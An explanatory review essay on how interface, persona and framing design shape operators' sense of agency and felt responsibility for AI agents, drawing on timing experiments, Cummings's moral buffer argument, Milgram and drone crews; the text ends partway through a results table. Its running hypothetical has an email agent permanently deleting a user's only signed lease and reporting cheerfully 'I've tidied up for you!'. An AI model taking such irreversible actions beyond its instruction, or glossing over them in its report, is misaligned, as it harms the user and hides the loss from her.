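# Can interface and persona design keep people feeling responsible for what their AI agents do?

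## What it means to feel responsible for an agent's actions

An AI agent is a software system or robot that carries out a task with some freedom over how. Its operator, called the principal in law and economics, is the person who instructs or supervises it and on whose behalf it acts. Operators now let agents handle their email, shopping and code, and often see only the finished result. Whether they still feel that the result is theirs is partly a question for psychology, which studied the experience of controlling events long before AI agents existed. It is also a question for human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines, because designers choose what the operator sees, how the agent looks and sounds, and what to call it.

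In a hypothetical case, an operator types "clear my inbox" to an email agent and walks away. By the time she returns, the agent has emptied the inbox by filing the newsletters, throwing out several hundred old threads and permanently deleting the only copy of a signed lease. Asking whether she feels responsible could mean at least five different things.

*Actual control* is how far she could have altered the outcome by wording the instruction differently, changing a setting or pressing stop. It depends on the set-up, not on what she feels. The *feeling of agency* is the immediate, unreflective "I did that" that comes with flicking a switch and seeing the light go on. The *judgement of agency* is her considered answer when asked whether she caused the deletion. (Psychologists often group feeling and judgement together as the *sense of agency*, the experience of controlling one's actions and,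 through them, events in the world.) *Psychological ownership* is the sense that a product or result, here the clean inbox, is "mine". *Accepted accountability* is her readiness to explain the loss to her landlord and bear the cost of putting it right. Other people can hold her accountable whether or not she accepts it. *Felt responsibility* is the belief behind that acceptance, that she is answerable for the outcome whatever others or the law say.

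Any of these can be high while another is low. Suppose the agent had shown her a list of deletions with an undo button that worked for thirty days, and she never opened it. She would have had plenty of control but no feeling of agency. Suppose instead that the agent had already deleted the lease, but it seemed to vanish just as she clicked an "approve" button that did nothing. She would have felt agency despite having no control. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes the facts of agency from the experience of it because people sometimes feel they have done things they haven't, and sometimes do things without feeling responsible for the outcome. On Monday she may reread her instruction and conclude that she caused the loss, even though she didn't feel that way on Friday. She may be proud of "my" tidy inbox and blame the agent for the lease. If she runs a small firm and an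 employee gave the instruction, she may apologise to the landlord and pay, even though she had no control, feeling of agency or sense of ownership.

People's feeling of agency can differ from their judgement of it, partly because the two arise in different ways. On the comparator model, the standard account of the feeling, the brain sends a command to the muscles and a copy of it to an internal model, which predicts the sensory result. If the prediction matches what the person senses, she experiences the event as her own doing. When an agent deletes a lease, the internal model can't predict the deletion from any command to the operator's muscles. But the operator can still judge afterwards that she caused it, because people also work out what they must have done, much as they work out the causes of anything else. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) report in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency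 When Instructing a Computer to Act* that people judged they had caused an outcome they had no immediate feeling of causing.

An operator can have a sense of agency over different things. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, distinguishes the experience of making a decision from those of moving one's body and producing an external effect, and argues that research has neglected the first. In the inbox case, the operator decided to clear the inbox but did not decide that the lease was clutter, so a rating of how far she felt in control could refer to either decision.

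### Ratings and behaviour

Actual control is the easiest of the five to measure in a laboratory, because the experimenter sets it. Outside the laboratory, an investigator would have to compare what the agent does under different instructions. If the agent deleted the lease in 30 of 100 trial runs after "clear my inbox", and in 2 of 100 after "archive the newsletters and delete nothing", her choice of words changed the risk by 28 percentage points. This influence amounts to control only if she could have known about it beforehand.

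Researchers measure the judgement of agency by asking participants afterwards whether they caused an outcome or felt in control of it, with answers given on a scale or as yes or no. Questionnaires can measure psychological ownership ("this feels like mine") and accountability ("I would answer for this") in the same way. Ratings address these judgements directly, but Lush and Dienes (2019), in *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, warn that they are open to demand characteristics, meaning that participants may give the answer they think the experimenter wants. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also points out that "Did you do that?" is an odd question when nobody else could have done it, though it is less odd when an AI agent is involved. The wording matters too, because "caused", "controlled", "responsible" and "to blame" mean different things,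 and a study that uses one of them has not measured the others.

Researchers can check what people say against what they do. They can record whether operators read the agent's plan before approving it, whether they step in, and whether they give up money or time to repair the damage. Didion and colleagues mention that gamblers bet more when they place the bet themselves than when somebody else does, at the same odds, which suggests an inflated sense of control. Behaviour is harder to fake than a rating because it takes time or money, but it is also harder to interpret. An operator who spends her Saturday recovering the lease may feel responsible, or she may just need the lease. Researchers can separate the two only by changing the agent's design while keeping the stakes the same.

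### Measuring the feeling by time

Asking people about their feeling of agency turns it into a judgement, so researchers look for indirect signs of it. One sign is that people perceive the predictable effects of their own actions as weaker than the same effects when something else causes them. The sign researchers use most is *intentional binding*, the tendency to judge the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was.

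Suppose a woman presses a key, hears a tone 500 milliseconds (ms) later, and estimates the gap at 440 ms. Her error is 440 − 500 = −60 ms. This error alone doesn't show that acting changed her perception, because people misjudge short intervals for many reasons unrelated to agency. The experimenter needs a comparison, such as a condition in which she watches the key go down by itself. If she estimates that 500 ms gap at 490 ms, her error is −10 ms. The binding effect is the 50 ms difference, which is how much acting shortened the gap she perceived. If she had estimated 440 ms in both conditions, there would be no binding effect.

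In the first experiment in *Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024), the true gaps were 200, 400 and 800 ms in equal numbers, an average of about 467 ms. When a virtual button moved by itself, participants judged the gap to be 308 ms on average, about 159 ms too short, even though they had done nothing. When they pressed the button themselves, they judged it to be 271 ms. The binding effect is the 37 ms difference between the two conditions.

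That method, interval estimation, has participants judge a duration in milliseconds, whereas in the older clock method they report when each event happened. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, sat nine people in front of a clock hand that went round once every 2,560 ms. In some blocks of trials, participants either pressed a key whenever they liked or heard a tone, and reported where the clock hand had been at that moment. In other blocks, the key press caused the tone 250 ms later. Participants then placed the press 15 ms later and the tone 46 ms earlier than when each occurred alone, so the perceived gap shrank by 61 ms. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the participant's hand twitch and a tone followed, the shifts reversed, with the twitch placed 27 ms earlier and the tone 31 ms later. A pulse that clicked without moving the participant's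 hand produced hardly any shift.

The clock method shows whether the perceived time of the action or of the outcome has shifted, but it is slow, and participants have to watch the clock. Interval estimation gives only a single figure but leaves people free to look at something else, so experiments with computers tend to use it. In a third variant, participants reproduce the gap by pressing a key twice.

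All of these work best over fractions of a second. In a second experiment with twelve people, Haggard and colleagues found that the tone's shift fell from 97 ms at a delay of 250 ms to 11 ms at a delay of 650 ms, when the delay stayed constant within a block. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* reports that others have found binding at over two seconds, but accepts that the measure may suit longer tasks less well. An email agent takes minutes, so we can learn something from binding about the moment an operator gives the instruction, but very little about the moment she finds out the result.

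### Does binding track intention or causation?

The name "intentional binding" implies that intention makes an action and its effect seem closer together in time, but a belief that one caused the other is a rival explanation. Since Hume, philosophers have held that people infer causes partly from closeness in time. *Causal binding of actions to their effects* (Buehner and Humphreys, 2009) proposes that the influence also runs the other way, so that people who believe one event caused another experience the two as closer together.

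Marc Buehner then tested this with a machine, in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*. Participants predicted when a light would flash. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Causation Warps Our Perception of Time*, the flash followed either a signal light, the participant's own button press, or a button press by a separate machine. People expected the flash earlier after either kind of press than after the signal, with no significant difference between the two kinds of press. This complicates using binding to study delegation, because watching a machine cause the flash had much the same effect as causing it oneself.

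*Intentional binding without intentional action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019) offers stronger evidence than a mere failure to find a difference, because its Bayesian analysis can count in favour of "no difference" as well as against it. Participants in virtual-reality headsets either pressed a virtual button, kept still while a virtual hand in place of their own pressed it and they felt a tap on the finger, or saw the button go down with no hand there. A tone followed. The analysis indicated equal binding for the real and fake presses, and less for the button alone. In a follow-up, which NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) recounts from the team's side, people said they felt more agency when they really moved. Binding therefore did not reflect a difference in agency that participants could report.

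Wiesing and Zimmermann failed to reproduce this in three experiments with 26 people each. In every experiment, participants judged the gap after their own press as shorter than the gap after the fake hand's. In the closest copy of the original, the fake hand did no better than a button moving alone, and the average judgements were 378 ms for participants' own press and 410 ms for the fake hand's. The evidence for that difference was modest (the data fitted a difference about four times better than no difference), though it was far stronger in their first experiment. Why the two laboratories' results differ remains unclear. Wiesing and Zimmermann first suspected that participants' answers had drifted towards the average interval, but found no support for that and finally suggested the hand-tracking hardware as a possible explanation.

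Even if their result stands, it does not quite isolate intention, because a person who presses a button also feels her joints and muscles move, while a person who watches a fake hand does not. *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by comparing voluntary movements with passive ones, in which something else moves the participant's body. Participants gave shorter estimates for both kinds of movement than for an external event, but their estimates were no shorter for voluntary movements than for passive ones.

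The broadest evidence available supports the other side. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis that Haggard co-wrote, pools 75 published studies and finds that binding is stronger the more voluntary the action is. It also finds that how far the outcome seems to shift in time depends on the delay, on which sense perceives the outcome and on whether the outcome is pleasant. But those studies used the clock method, while the three experiments that contradict one another about intention all asked people to judge durations. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite work in which people's scores on the two methods did not correlate, so each side may be right about the method it used. Results also differ between duration methods. In *Method matters*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues had people estimate or reproduce the same intervals online and got different, often opposite, patterns,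 although they concede that one of their comparison conditions was flawed.

Voluntary action probably adds something to binding, at least when binding is measured with a clock, but perceived causation, predictability and touch can produce a good deal of it without any intention. If binding drops when a computer takes over part of a task, the operator may feel less agency, or the outcome may just have become harder to predict. The drop is good evidence of reduced agency only if the conditions match in perceived causation, predictability and touch.

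Kong notes that ratings and binding often do not correlate. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, a virtual-reality study, they correlated in only one of six combinations of movement and delay. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no correlation, though its questionnaire covers control over one's mind, body and surroundings in general, rather than control over a tone triggered by a key press. It seems safer to treat binding and ratings as measures of different things than as better and worse measures of the same thing. Neither shows whether someone would accept responsibility for losing a lease.

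### Someone to blame, or an extension of oneself

Designers can make an agent seem more or less like a person in several ways. *Persona* is the agent's name, voice, character and manner of speaking. *Embodiment* means giving the agent a physical or virtual body, or letting the operator act through one. *Framing* is how designers describe the agent to its user, for example as a tool, a teammate or an autonomous agent. The email agent could be a grey panel labelled "Mail Cleaner" with a progress bar, or it could be Sophie, who has a face and writes "I've tidied up for you!" Even if the code is identical, the two designs may lead to different levels of *mind perception*, which is how far people see something as able to plan and act, and to feel. Researchers usually measure this with ratings too.

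One prediction is that a humanlike agent gives people someone else to blame. A progress bar is hard to blame, but Sophie seems to have read the messages, formed a view of the lease and thrown it away, so the operator could blame her. Social psychologists have often suggested that the presence of other people weakens a person's own sense of agency, and an agent that seems to have a mind might have the same effect. Mary Cummings's idea of a moral buffer, the psychological distance that an interface puts between people and the harm they cause, raises a similar worry. But the prediction assumes that blame is a fixed quantity, so that any blame Sophie gets is taken off the operator. People may not reason like that. They can fully blame both a careless employee and the manager who hired him.

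The opposite prediction is that the humanlike agent becomes an extension of oneself. People can feel *vicarious agency*, a sense of agency over an action that someone or something else performed. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner's group, described by Didion and colleagues, an experimenter stood behind a participant and reached forward through the sleeves of a smock the participant was wearing. Participants reported some control over the arms, particularly when they heard each movement announced beforehand. Two people who act together can also feel that "we" did it. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* reports that binding showed a sign of this when the partner was a human but not when it was a computer. Whether a more humanlike computer would produce the same effect remains open. One view in the review is that the effect depends on the partner's humanness,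 so a persona should achieve little. The other is the "Media Equation", which holds that people treat computers as social actors in response to minimal human cues, so a name and a voice might be enough.

The two routes to extension require different kinds of agent, however. The arms in the smock felt like the participant's own because they seemed to have no plans apart from hers, whereas a partner in a "we" needs plans that she can understand and share. A face and a chatty manner may make an agent easier to treat as a partner but harder to experience as part of oneself. The opposing predictions could also both be correct on different measures. With Sophie, the operator might feel more strongly on Friday night that she had cleared the inbox herself, but still blame Sophie on Monday morning.

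## The moral buffer argument

Long before today's AI agents, engineers worried that automation might weaken its users' sense of responsibility. In 1983 Thomas Sheridan and colleagues warned that people may feel an automated system is in complete control and disclaim responsibility for its errors. Mary Cummings, an engineer who had flown fighter jets for the US Navy, turned this worry into an argument about interface design. In *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces* (2003), she examined the Tactical Tomahawk, a missile that an operator can redirect in flight with a mouse click. She suggested that a "user-friendly" interface for such a weapon could make its controllers feel less responsible, so that they decide faster and think less about the consequences. *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) discussed weapons that need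 a person only when the goal changes, and swarms, which move people even further from the decision.

Cummings (2006) gave the argument its fullest form in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. She argued that a screen or an automated recommendation can act as a moral buffer, letting people feel distant from what they have done. By then the argument covered decision support systems in general, meaning software that recommends a course of action or helps someone choose one.

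Part of that distance is physical. Cummings mentions missiles, used by the US military in Iraq, that can hit a target over 1,000 miles away, and draws on the military historian Dave Grossman, who reports that soldiers often refuse to kill hand to hand but almost never refuse to fire from afar. (Hand-to-hand fighting is also far more dangerous for the soldier, so fear may explain some of those refusals.)

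A screen can add to the distance by hiding the harm. Grossman calls this mechanical distance and gives video screens and thermal sights as examples. The person at the controls knows that someone will suffer but doesn't see or hear it, and the controls may look like a video game's.

The computer can also start to seem like an authority. Cummings points to systems with "low observability", which do a lot without asking and report little of what they do. People start to treat such a system as an agent with a will of its own. Airline pilots, for example, ask "Why did it do that?" about their flight software. Once the system's recommendations seem authoritative, a user can tell herself that she only followed them. The operator in the inbox case could meet all three conditions. She was away when the agent acted, she never saw the lease, and she may assume that the agent can recognize clutter.

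### The missile planner's dog

Cummings gives the example of a real program for planning missile strikes, built on Microsoft Excel, whose designers represented the help feature with a happy, cute dog. She writes that the likely user is a mid-career officer with the authority to choose targets, and she thought the dog could make that officer feel more detached from "planning certain death". In her view, making the task more fun is the wrong way to relieve stress, though someone might defend the dog on those grounds.

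Cummings's medical example is APACHE, a system that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it. But if it keeps being right, overworked staff may come to follow it by default. She imagines one of them saying that the computer made the decision to turn off life support.

In both examples, the effect on responsibility is hypothetical. Cummings reports no experiment in which officers planned strikes with and without the dog, and no interviews with doctors who had disowned a decision because of APACHE. She also describes real disasters, but they don't show that people felt less responsible. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending towards them. It was climbing, but their display didn't show the rate of change in altitude. During the Iraq war, operators of the Patriot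 missile system had confusing displays and only ten seconds to veto the computer's choice, and the system shot down two friendly aircraft. Better displays might have saved lives in both cases without changing how responsible anyone felt. Cummings accepts that designers could call these usability failures, but she thinks there is a deeper problem of accountability.

Cummings cites measurements for some steps of the argument. In one experiment, 39 of 40 people followed wrong computer prompts even though they could have checked them. In another, people who had to justify their decisions in a simulated flight made fewer such mistakes. In a third study, researchers interviewed 29 male computer science students and found that the students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. None of this shows that users felt less responsible. People can follow bad advice and still feel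 responsible for it, and the students may have blamed the computer without excusing its user. Cummings writes that the loss of moral responsibility through interfaces is "not as clearly understood" as its loss in groups, and asks for more research. Later researchers have taken up the question, for instance in an experiment with military cadets and drones that belongs with the timing studies.

She advises designers to keep the operator involved in decisions, even if that means more work and less efficiency. She also urges care with anything that makes a lethal system resemble a game, and with any interface that demands a very quick decision. She recommends involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people put in less effort when they share a task. She expects most accountability to come from organisations and their rules rather than from interface design.

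### What Milgram's experiments can support

Cummings relies on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, run at Yale in 1961 and 1962, for evidence that distance changes behaviour. An experimenter told each participant, the "teacher", to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. In Milgram's baseline version, the learner sat in the next room and the teacher could hear him protest.

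Milgram varied this set-up many times. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against his original data sheets. These are the variations that bear most on the buffer argument, each with 40 participants:

| Set-up | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, no cries | 26 (65%) |
| Learner in the next room, audible protests | 25 (62.5%) |
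| Learner in the same room | 16 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 (30%) |
| Baseline, but the experimenter leaves the room | 9 (22.5%) |
| Baseline, but someone else gives the shocks while the participant reads out the questions | 37 (92.5%) |
| Baseline, but the teacher chooses the voltage | 1 (2.5%) |

Cummings writes that 70% of participants refused when the learner was in sight, compared with 35% when he was out of contact. The 70% comes from the version in which participants had to hold the learner's hand down. When the learner was in the same room but they did not have to touch him, 60% refused. Her comparison therefore mixes the effect of seeing someone suffer with the effect of physically forcing him.

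The result for audible protests fits her argument less well. If people cause harm because an interface hides it, hearing the victim should have made a large difference, but it changed the outcome for one person in 40. *The Obedience Experiments* describes the learner pounding on the wall after 300 volts even in the silent version. Still, teachers learned far more from screams than from pounding, and most carried on. Obedience fell clearly only when the learner was in the room. A notification that the agent has permanently deleted 300 threads may be more like hearing the learner through the wall than being in the same room.

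Milgram's results are also hard to apply to the officer at the missile planner because Milgram's teachers were following orders. Cummings insists that users like the officer are decision makers with real authority, not people "just following orders". When teachers could choose the voltage themselves, only one went to the maximum, and 95% never reached 150 volts, even though the learner was still in the next room. Distance made people more willing to obey an order to cause harm, but it did not make them cause severe harm without one. Milgram's results therefore apply to a weapon controller, or a user of an email agent, only if the computer gives the person orders as the experimenter did.

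It is less clear whether an agent needs to look like a legitimate authority. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 variations of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants, and compared their features. People obeyed less when the victim was closer, as Cummings would expect, but the strongest influence was whether the experimenter gave explicit directions. His status mattered less than textbooks suggest. When an apparent fellow participant took charge, 11 of 20 people still went to 450 volts. On this evidence, an agent that writes "Delete these now" might have more influence than one with an official-looking badge, although nobody in these experiments took orders from a machine.

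The version in which someone else gave the shocks comes closest to delegation. The participant read out the questions, another person pressed the switches, and almost everybody continued to the end. But that participant was an assistant, whereas the user of an AI agent sets the task. Experiments on cheating through a machine, discussed later, put people in the user's position.

Milgram's figures also have weaknesses. The difference in obedience between the next-room and same-room conditions is nine people. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb, quoted by Medical Xpress (2024), points out that Milgram ran these experiments at different times, so something other than distance may have changed. Haslam and colleagues add that the experimenter often departed from his script and that many participants seem to have doubted that the set-up was real. The figures also count who obeyed, which doesn't show who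 felt responsible. A teacher may have stopped because he felt responsible or because he found the screaming unbearable, and one who went on may have felt responsible throughout.

### Disowning an act

Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement describes how someone may do harm and feel little about it. According to the theory, most people avoid cruelty partly because they expect to condemn themselves for it. They can switch off that self-condemnation by telling themselves that the harm serves a good cause, giving it a harmless name, playing down the damage, or thinking of the victim as less than human or as deserving it.

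Two other ways concern responsibility directly. In *displacement of responsibility*, a person treats the act as someone else's, usually that of an authority who ordered it. In *diffusion of responsibility*, so many people contribute to the act that each feels little or no responsibility for it. The inbox operator displaces responsibility if she thinks "the agent recommended it". She diffuses it if she thinks that her instruction, the agent's model, the email provider's settings and a colleague's request for a tidy account all made the lease disappear, so no one really deleted it.

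Cummings distinguishes her idea of a moral buffer from Bandura's moral disengagement. Disengagement happens in a person, whereas a buffer is an object or process, such as an interface, that makes disengagement easier. The distinction is useful to designers because they can change the buffer. For example, Sophie, the chatty version of the email agent, says "I've tidied up for you!", which makes permanent deletion sound harmless. A designer could replace that message with a list of what was deleted.

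But people also make excuses after the event. A doctor who says "the computer decided" may have agonised over the decision and thought of the excuse only when the family asked. If so, the excuse spared her some blame or guilt, but using the computer did not make her careless. To show that a buffer affects the decision itself, researchers would have to measure felt responsibility before or during the act, or show that people check less when the buffer is there.

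Diffusion of responsibility also makes two pieces of Cummings's advice conflict. In 2006 she recommended involving as few people as possible, and suspected that a computer could count as one more member of the group. Cummings (2010) repeated that distance makes people more willing to use deadly force, and added that drones had cut the time for finding and authorising a target from days or weeks to minutes or hours. She also said drones might make strikes more ethical, because lawyers, politicians and commanders can all watch the same video and agree on what to do. Sharing the video might correct a mistake that one person would miss, but it also gives each viewer several other people to whom they can pass the responsibility.

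### Drone crews

Drone crews seem like a good test of the buffer argument. They work at consoles, often thousands of miles from the people they kill, and go home at the end of a shift. If distance alone created a moral buffer, the work should trouble them little.

Lee, in *The Distance Paradox*, found otherwise in the Royal Air Force. Between 2016 and 2018 he observed two squadrons that flew the Reaper drone and interviewed 90 people in the Reaper community. Aircrew had never been further from their targets, yet at full zoom Reaper crews saw them about as closely as First World War pilots did when firing from around 100 yards. They might also watch one person for weeks before a strike. A sensor operator whom Lee calls Simmo described coming back from a school trip with children and, 18 hours later, watching a prisoner being beheaded and being unable to stop it.

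Evidence is mixed on how common such distress is and how it compares with that of other crews. Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) reports that a 2023 review found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews than in the crews of ordinary military aircraft. Duque notes in *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field* that this was a narrative review, meaning it discussed earlier studies without pooling their results. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, cites one study that found no significant difference in diagnoses between pilots of the two kinds of aircraft, and another account reporting more symptoms in drone crews.

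*The War You Never Leave* (2025) reports that 4.3% of the US Air Force drone operators in one study had moderate to severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 10–18% of troops returning from deployment. The rate for drone operators in military records had been below 1%, so the measured rate depends heavily on whether researchers ask operators about their symptoms or count diagnoses. Because PTSD is largely a reaction to fear and drone operators are not under fire, their lower rate doesn't show that a moral buffer protects them.

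*Moral injury*, the lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust that can follow a violation of one's own moral beliefs, is more relevant here. It is still uncertain how often drone crews suffer from it. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) reports that the US defence bill of December 2025 told the Pentagon to find out how common moral injury, PTSD, depression and burnout are among them.

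Even a reliable figure for moral injury would not show how responsible crews feel. The usual definitions cover harm people do, fail to prevent or witness. Simmo's distress came from a murder someone else committed. He may have felt helpless, or guilty for not stopping it, but he can't have felt that he had done it. A crew member who carried out a strike might be just as distressed and still believe that the commander who ordered it was responsible. To separate distress from felt responsibility, researchers would have to ask crews about both, and compare strikes they carried out with violence they only saw.

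The crews' accounts refute the simplest version of the buffer argument, in which physical distance is enough. They are less of a problem for the version in which the buffer comes from a screen that hides the harm, because a Reaper's screen shows the harm in detail. Detailed video probably removes that part of the buffer for many people, though not for everyone. Lee also quotes the First World War pilot James McCudden, who shot down a German crew and wrote that they "deserved to die" because they had been slack in training. Pilots then fought at close range, yet he still found a way to distance himself from the men he had killed. Video also doesn't stop a crew from thinking that their commander, or the software that picked out the target, made the real decision.

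Most software agents resemble the Tomahawk more than the Reaper, because the user doesn't see the people they affect. If an agent cancels a stranger's booking or sends an insulting reply, the user sees only a message that the task is complete.

### Commanders who use AI

In recent military writing, the concern has shifted from operators to commanders. Filler's 2026 chapter, *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that the most pressing ethical danger of military AI is that commanders will use it as a pretext for giving up their own judgement. He says AI could become a "moral car wash", in which layers of computation, confidence scores and approvals separate the commander from the killing until it feels authorised by the system rather than chosen by the commander. When an algorithm predicts an imminent attack with high confidence, a leader may feel that it forced the decision to strike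 first, which makes the algorithm a "synthetic scapegoat".

This is displacement in Bandura's sense. Filler also describes diffusion, in which one system gathers the data, another classifies the target and another assigns a confidence score, while the people around them each see themselves as technicians who contributed a small part. Filler accepts the evidence that drone crews are not detached, and thinks the greater problem with remote war is that the attacker no longer faces the danger that once made people hesitate.

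He thinks commanders are accountable for the AI systems they authorise, just as a navy holds a ship's captain responsible for a negligent collision even if she was asleep at the time. The danger, in his view, is that commanders stop feeling accountable even though they still are. But he recognises that senior leaders may push the blame down to operators who could not have intervened, a problem that Madeleine Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

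In fast operations a person may have no time to intervene, so Filler wants "structural friction" earlier, in the form of testing, legal review and limits on what the system may do, rather than a better screen or a bigger stop button. He argues that a commander who can't explain when a system is reliable should not delegate lethal decisions to it. But he also warns that a commander who rejects a more precise system to keep a clear conscience may kill civilians who would have survived had it been used. Filler draws on history, philosophy and other people's research, but he doesn't measure how commanders feel when they use such systems, so his account of their psychology, like much of Cummings's, is a plausible prediction.

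Other writers expect people who use AI to remain responsible, or even to feel more responsible. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will. This is a claim about who is responsible, whereas Alexander, a US Navy officer, writes about what operators feel. He thinks an operator may become "enmeshed" with an autonomous weapon and feel morally burdened by what it does, even when she did not choose the target. As evidence that soldiers form bonds with machines, he cites bomb disposal teams who named their robots, mourned them and occasionally risked their lives for them. He also borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. We expect the driver to feel worse than a bystander would, and might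 think less of him if he didn't.

Alexander calls his argument a "theoretical exploration", and notes that the only evidence on distress from such new weapons comes from drone crews, who still make the decision to fire. Grieving for a robot is also different from feeling responsible for what it did. The lorry driver is a better parallel, but he feels responsible only after the accident. Alexander quotes the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who suspects that troops who fight from a distance may come to terms with what they did only long after their service, if ever. If an operator begins to feel responsible years later, that feeling can't have made her more careful at the time.

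## Timing experiments with automation and computer commands

Researchers can test for a feeling of agency within a second or two of an act, before people have had time to make excuses for it or come to terms with it. Studies of automation have mostly used intentional binding, in which people judge the time between an action and its outcome. A shorter judged interval suggests a stronger feeling of agency, as long as the conditions don't also differ in predictability, touch or perceived causation. Several groups also collected ratings, which did not always change when binding did.

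### Taking over a pilot's decisions

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, gave 13 people a simulated autopilot to supervise. All came from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, but none had particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. They watched an aircraft follow its flight path until the system drew a red circle around another aircraft in the way. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it. The button press set off a green light and a short sound. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay.

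At each level of automation, the computer took over one more of these steps. At the lowest level, it only spotted the other aircraft, and participants did the rest. At the second, it also chose the heading, which participants entered and engaged. At the third, it entered the heading too, so participants only pressed the button to engage it. At the highest level, the computer did everything while participants watched. After each set of nine trials, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

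With every step that the computer took over, participants judged the gap to be longer and rated themselves as less of a cause. The three conditions in which they pressed the button are the most informative to compare, because the press felt the same and set off the same light and sound each time. Touch therefore can't explain why the gap seemed longer when the computer had chosen the heading. What a person does before the final click seems to matter. If so, an operator who clicks "approve" under a plan that her agent wrote may have a weaker feeling of agency than one who clicks the same button under her own plan. The fully automatic condition is harder to compare with the others, because participants there didn't press the button and timed the gap from the light and sound instead.

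Attention and predictability could still account for some of the difference. Someone who has just worked out a heading is more absorbed in the task than someone waiting to press a button, and has a better idea of what should happen next. The effect also appeared only at the two longer delays, even though binding usually fades as delays grow. Berberian and colleagues suggest that each task has its own "window of opportunity" for binding, and compare this with rats, which learn to avoid a food most easily when illness follows at a delay that fits their normal digestion. They did not test this explanation. Each participant also made only three estimates for each delay in each condition.

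The two measures also agreed closely. In each participant, longer judged gaps went with lower ratings, with an average correlation of −0.84. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each correlation rests on only four points, one for each level of automation. Anything that rises steadily with automation will correlate strongly with anything that falls steadily with it. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, also warn that people who notice several conditions in an experiment tend to rate each one differently, even when their sense of agency is the same, and the conditions here were impossible to miss. Still, the ratings were accurate in that participants did contribute less as automation increased.

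### When help weakens agency and when it strengthens it

Milder help may reduce people's sense of agency less. In *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (2012), Coyle, Moore and colleagues had 24 people move a mouse pointer to whichever of two green targets they liked. Hitting the target caused a beep 150, 400 or 700 ms later. An algorithm pulled the pointer towards the nearest target, and the researchers set the pull to zero, mild, medium or high. At the high setting, the pointer carried on to the target even if the participant stopped moving the mouse.

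Participants judged the gap between the hit and the beep to be about 17 ms too short without help and 16 ms too short with mild help. They judged it 10 ms too long with medium help and 5 ms too long with high help. Coyle and colleagues think there may be a tipping point below which a computer can assist people without weakening their feeling of agency. Participants' comments suggest that they noticed even the mild help, so if the tipping point is real, designers don't have to hide assistance to preserve that feeling.

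The evidence for a tipping point is weak. The overall difference between the four settings only just reached the usual cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.05). The difference between mild and medium help was 26 ms, while participants' averages typically varied by 70 to 86 ms around the mean. The sense of agency did not weaken further at the high setting, even though the computer was doing much more of the work. The researchers did not ask participants to rate their agency, so it is also unclear whether participants would have said that the help reduced it.

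In some tasks, help from a computer increases people's sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review partly from ONERA, describes a game in which players moved a dot that responded late to their commands. When the computer ignored their wrong commands, players had less control because much of what they did had no effect, but they performed better and felt more agency. In a later version, this happened even when the experimenters told participants about the help. The review also covers *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, in which people used a joystick to follow a moving target. Their sense of agency and performance both rose with automation, so operators may still feel agency when they contribute only a little and the machine does most of the work.

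These results conflict with the autopilot experiment if agency depends only on how much a person does, but less so if it also depends on success. Most computer users can move a pointer to a still target, so help probably could not improve their results much, whereas the delayed game was very hard without help. The review cites an experiment by Metcalfe and Greene (2007) in which people's judgements of agency closely followed how well they did, even when they knew that outside factors explained most of their performance.

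An operator whose AI agent does good work might feel a good deal of agency over it, but agency that comes from success is likely to disappear when the work goes wrong, which is when felt responsibility matters most. The sense of agency also depends on the kind of help the system gives. The review describes a semi-automatic system that blended an ideal path with the operator's own movements and kept the sense of agency about as high as manual control did. When the system instead supplied the end result, the sense of agency fell sharply. Someone who tells an agent to clear her inbox gets this second kind of help, since she sees the result but has no part in the steps that lead to it.

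### Pressing, tapping and speaking

The way an operator gives a command might affect the feeling too. In another experiment, Coyle and colleagues had people cause a tone either by pressing a key or by tapping their own forearm, where a microphone picked up the vibration. Limerick, Moore and Coyle, in *Empirical Evidence for a Diminished Sense of Agency in Speech Interfaces*, later compared pressing a key with saying "Go". Both groups used the clock method, and larger numbers mean more binding:

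| Experiment | People analysed | Delay before the tone | Key press | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coyle and colleagues | 18 | 250 ms | 43 ms | Tap on forearm: 109 ms |
| Limerick and colleagues, first experiment | 14 | 500 ms | 46 ms | Saying "Go": 46 ms |
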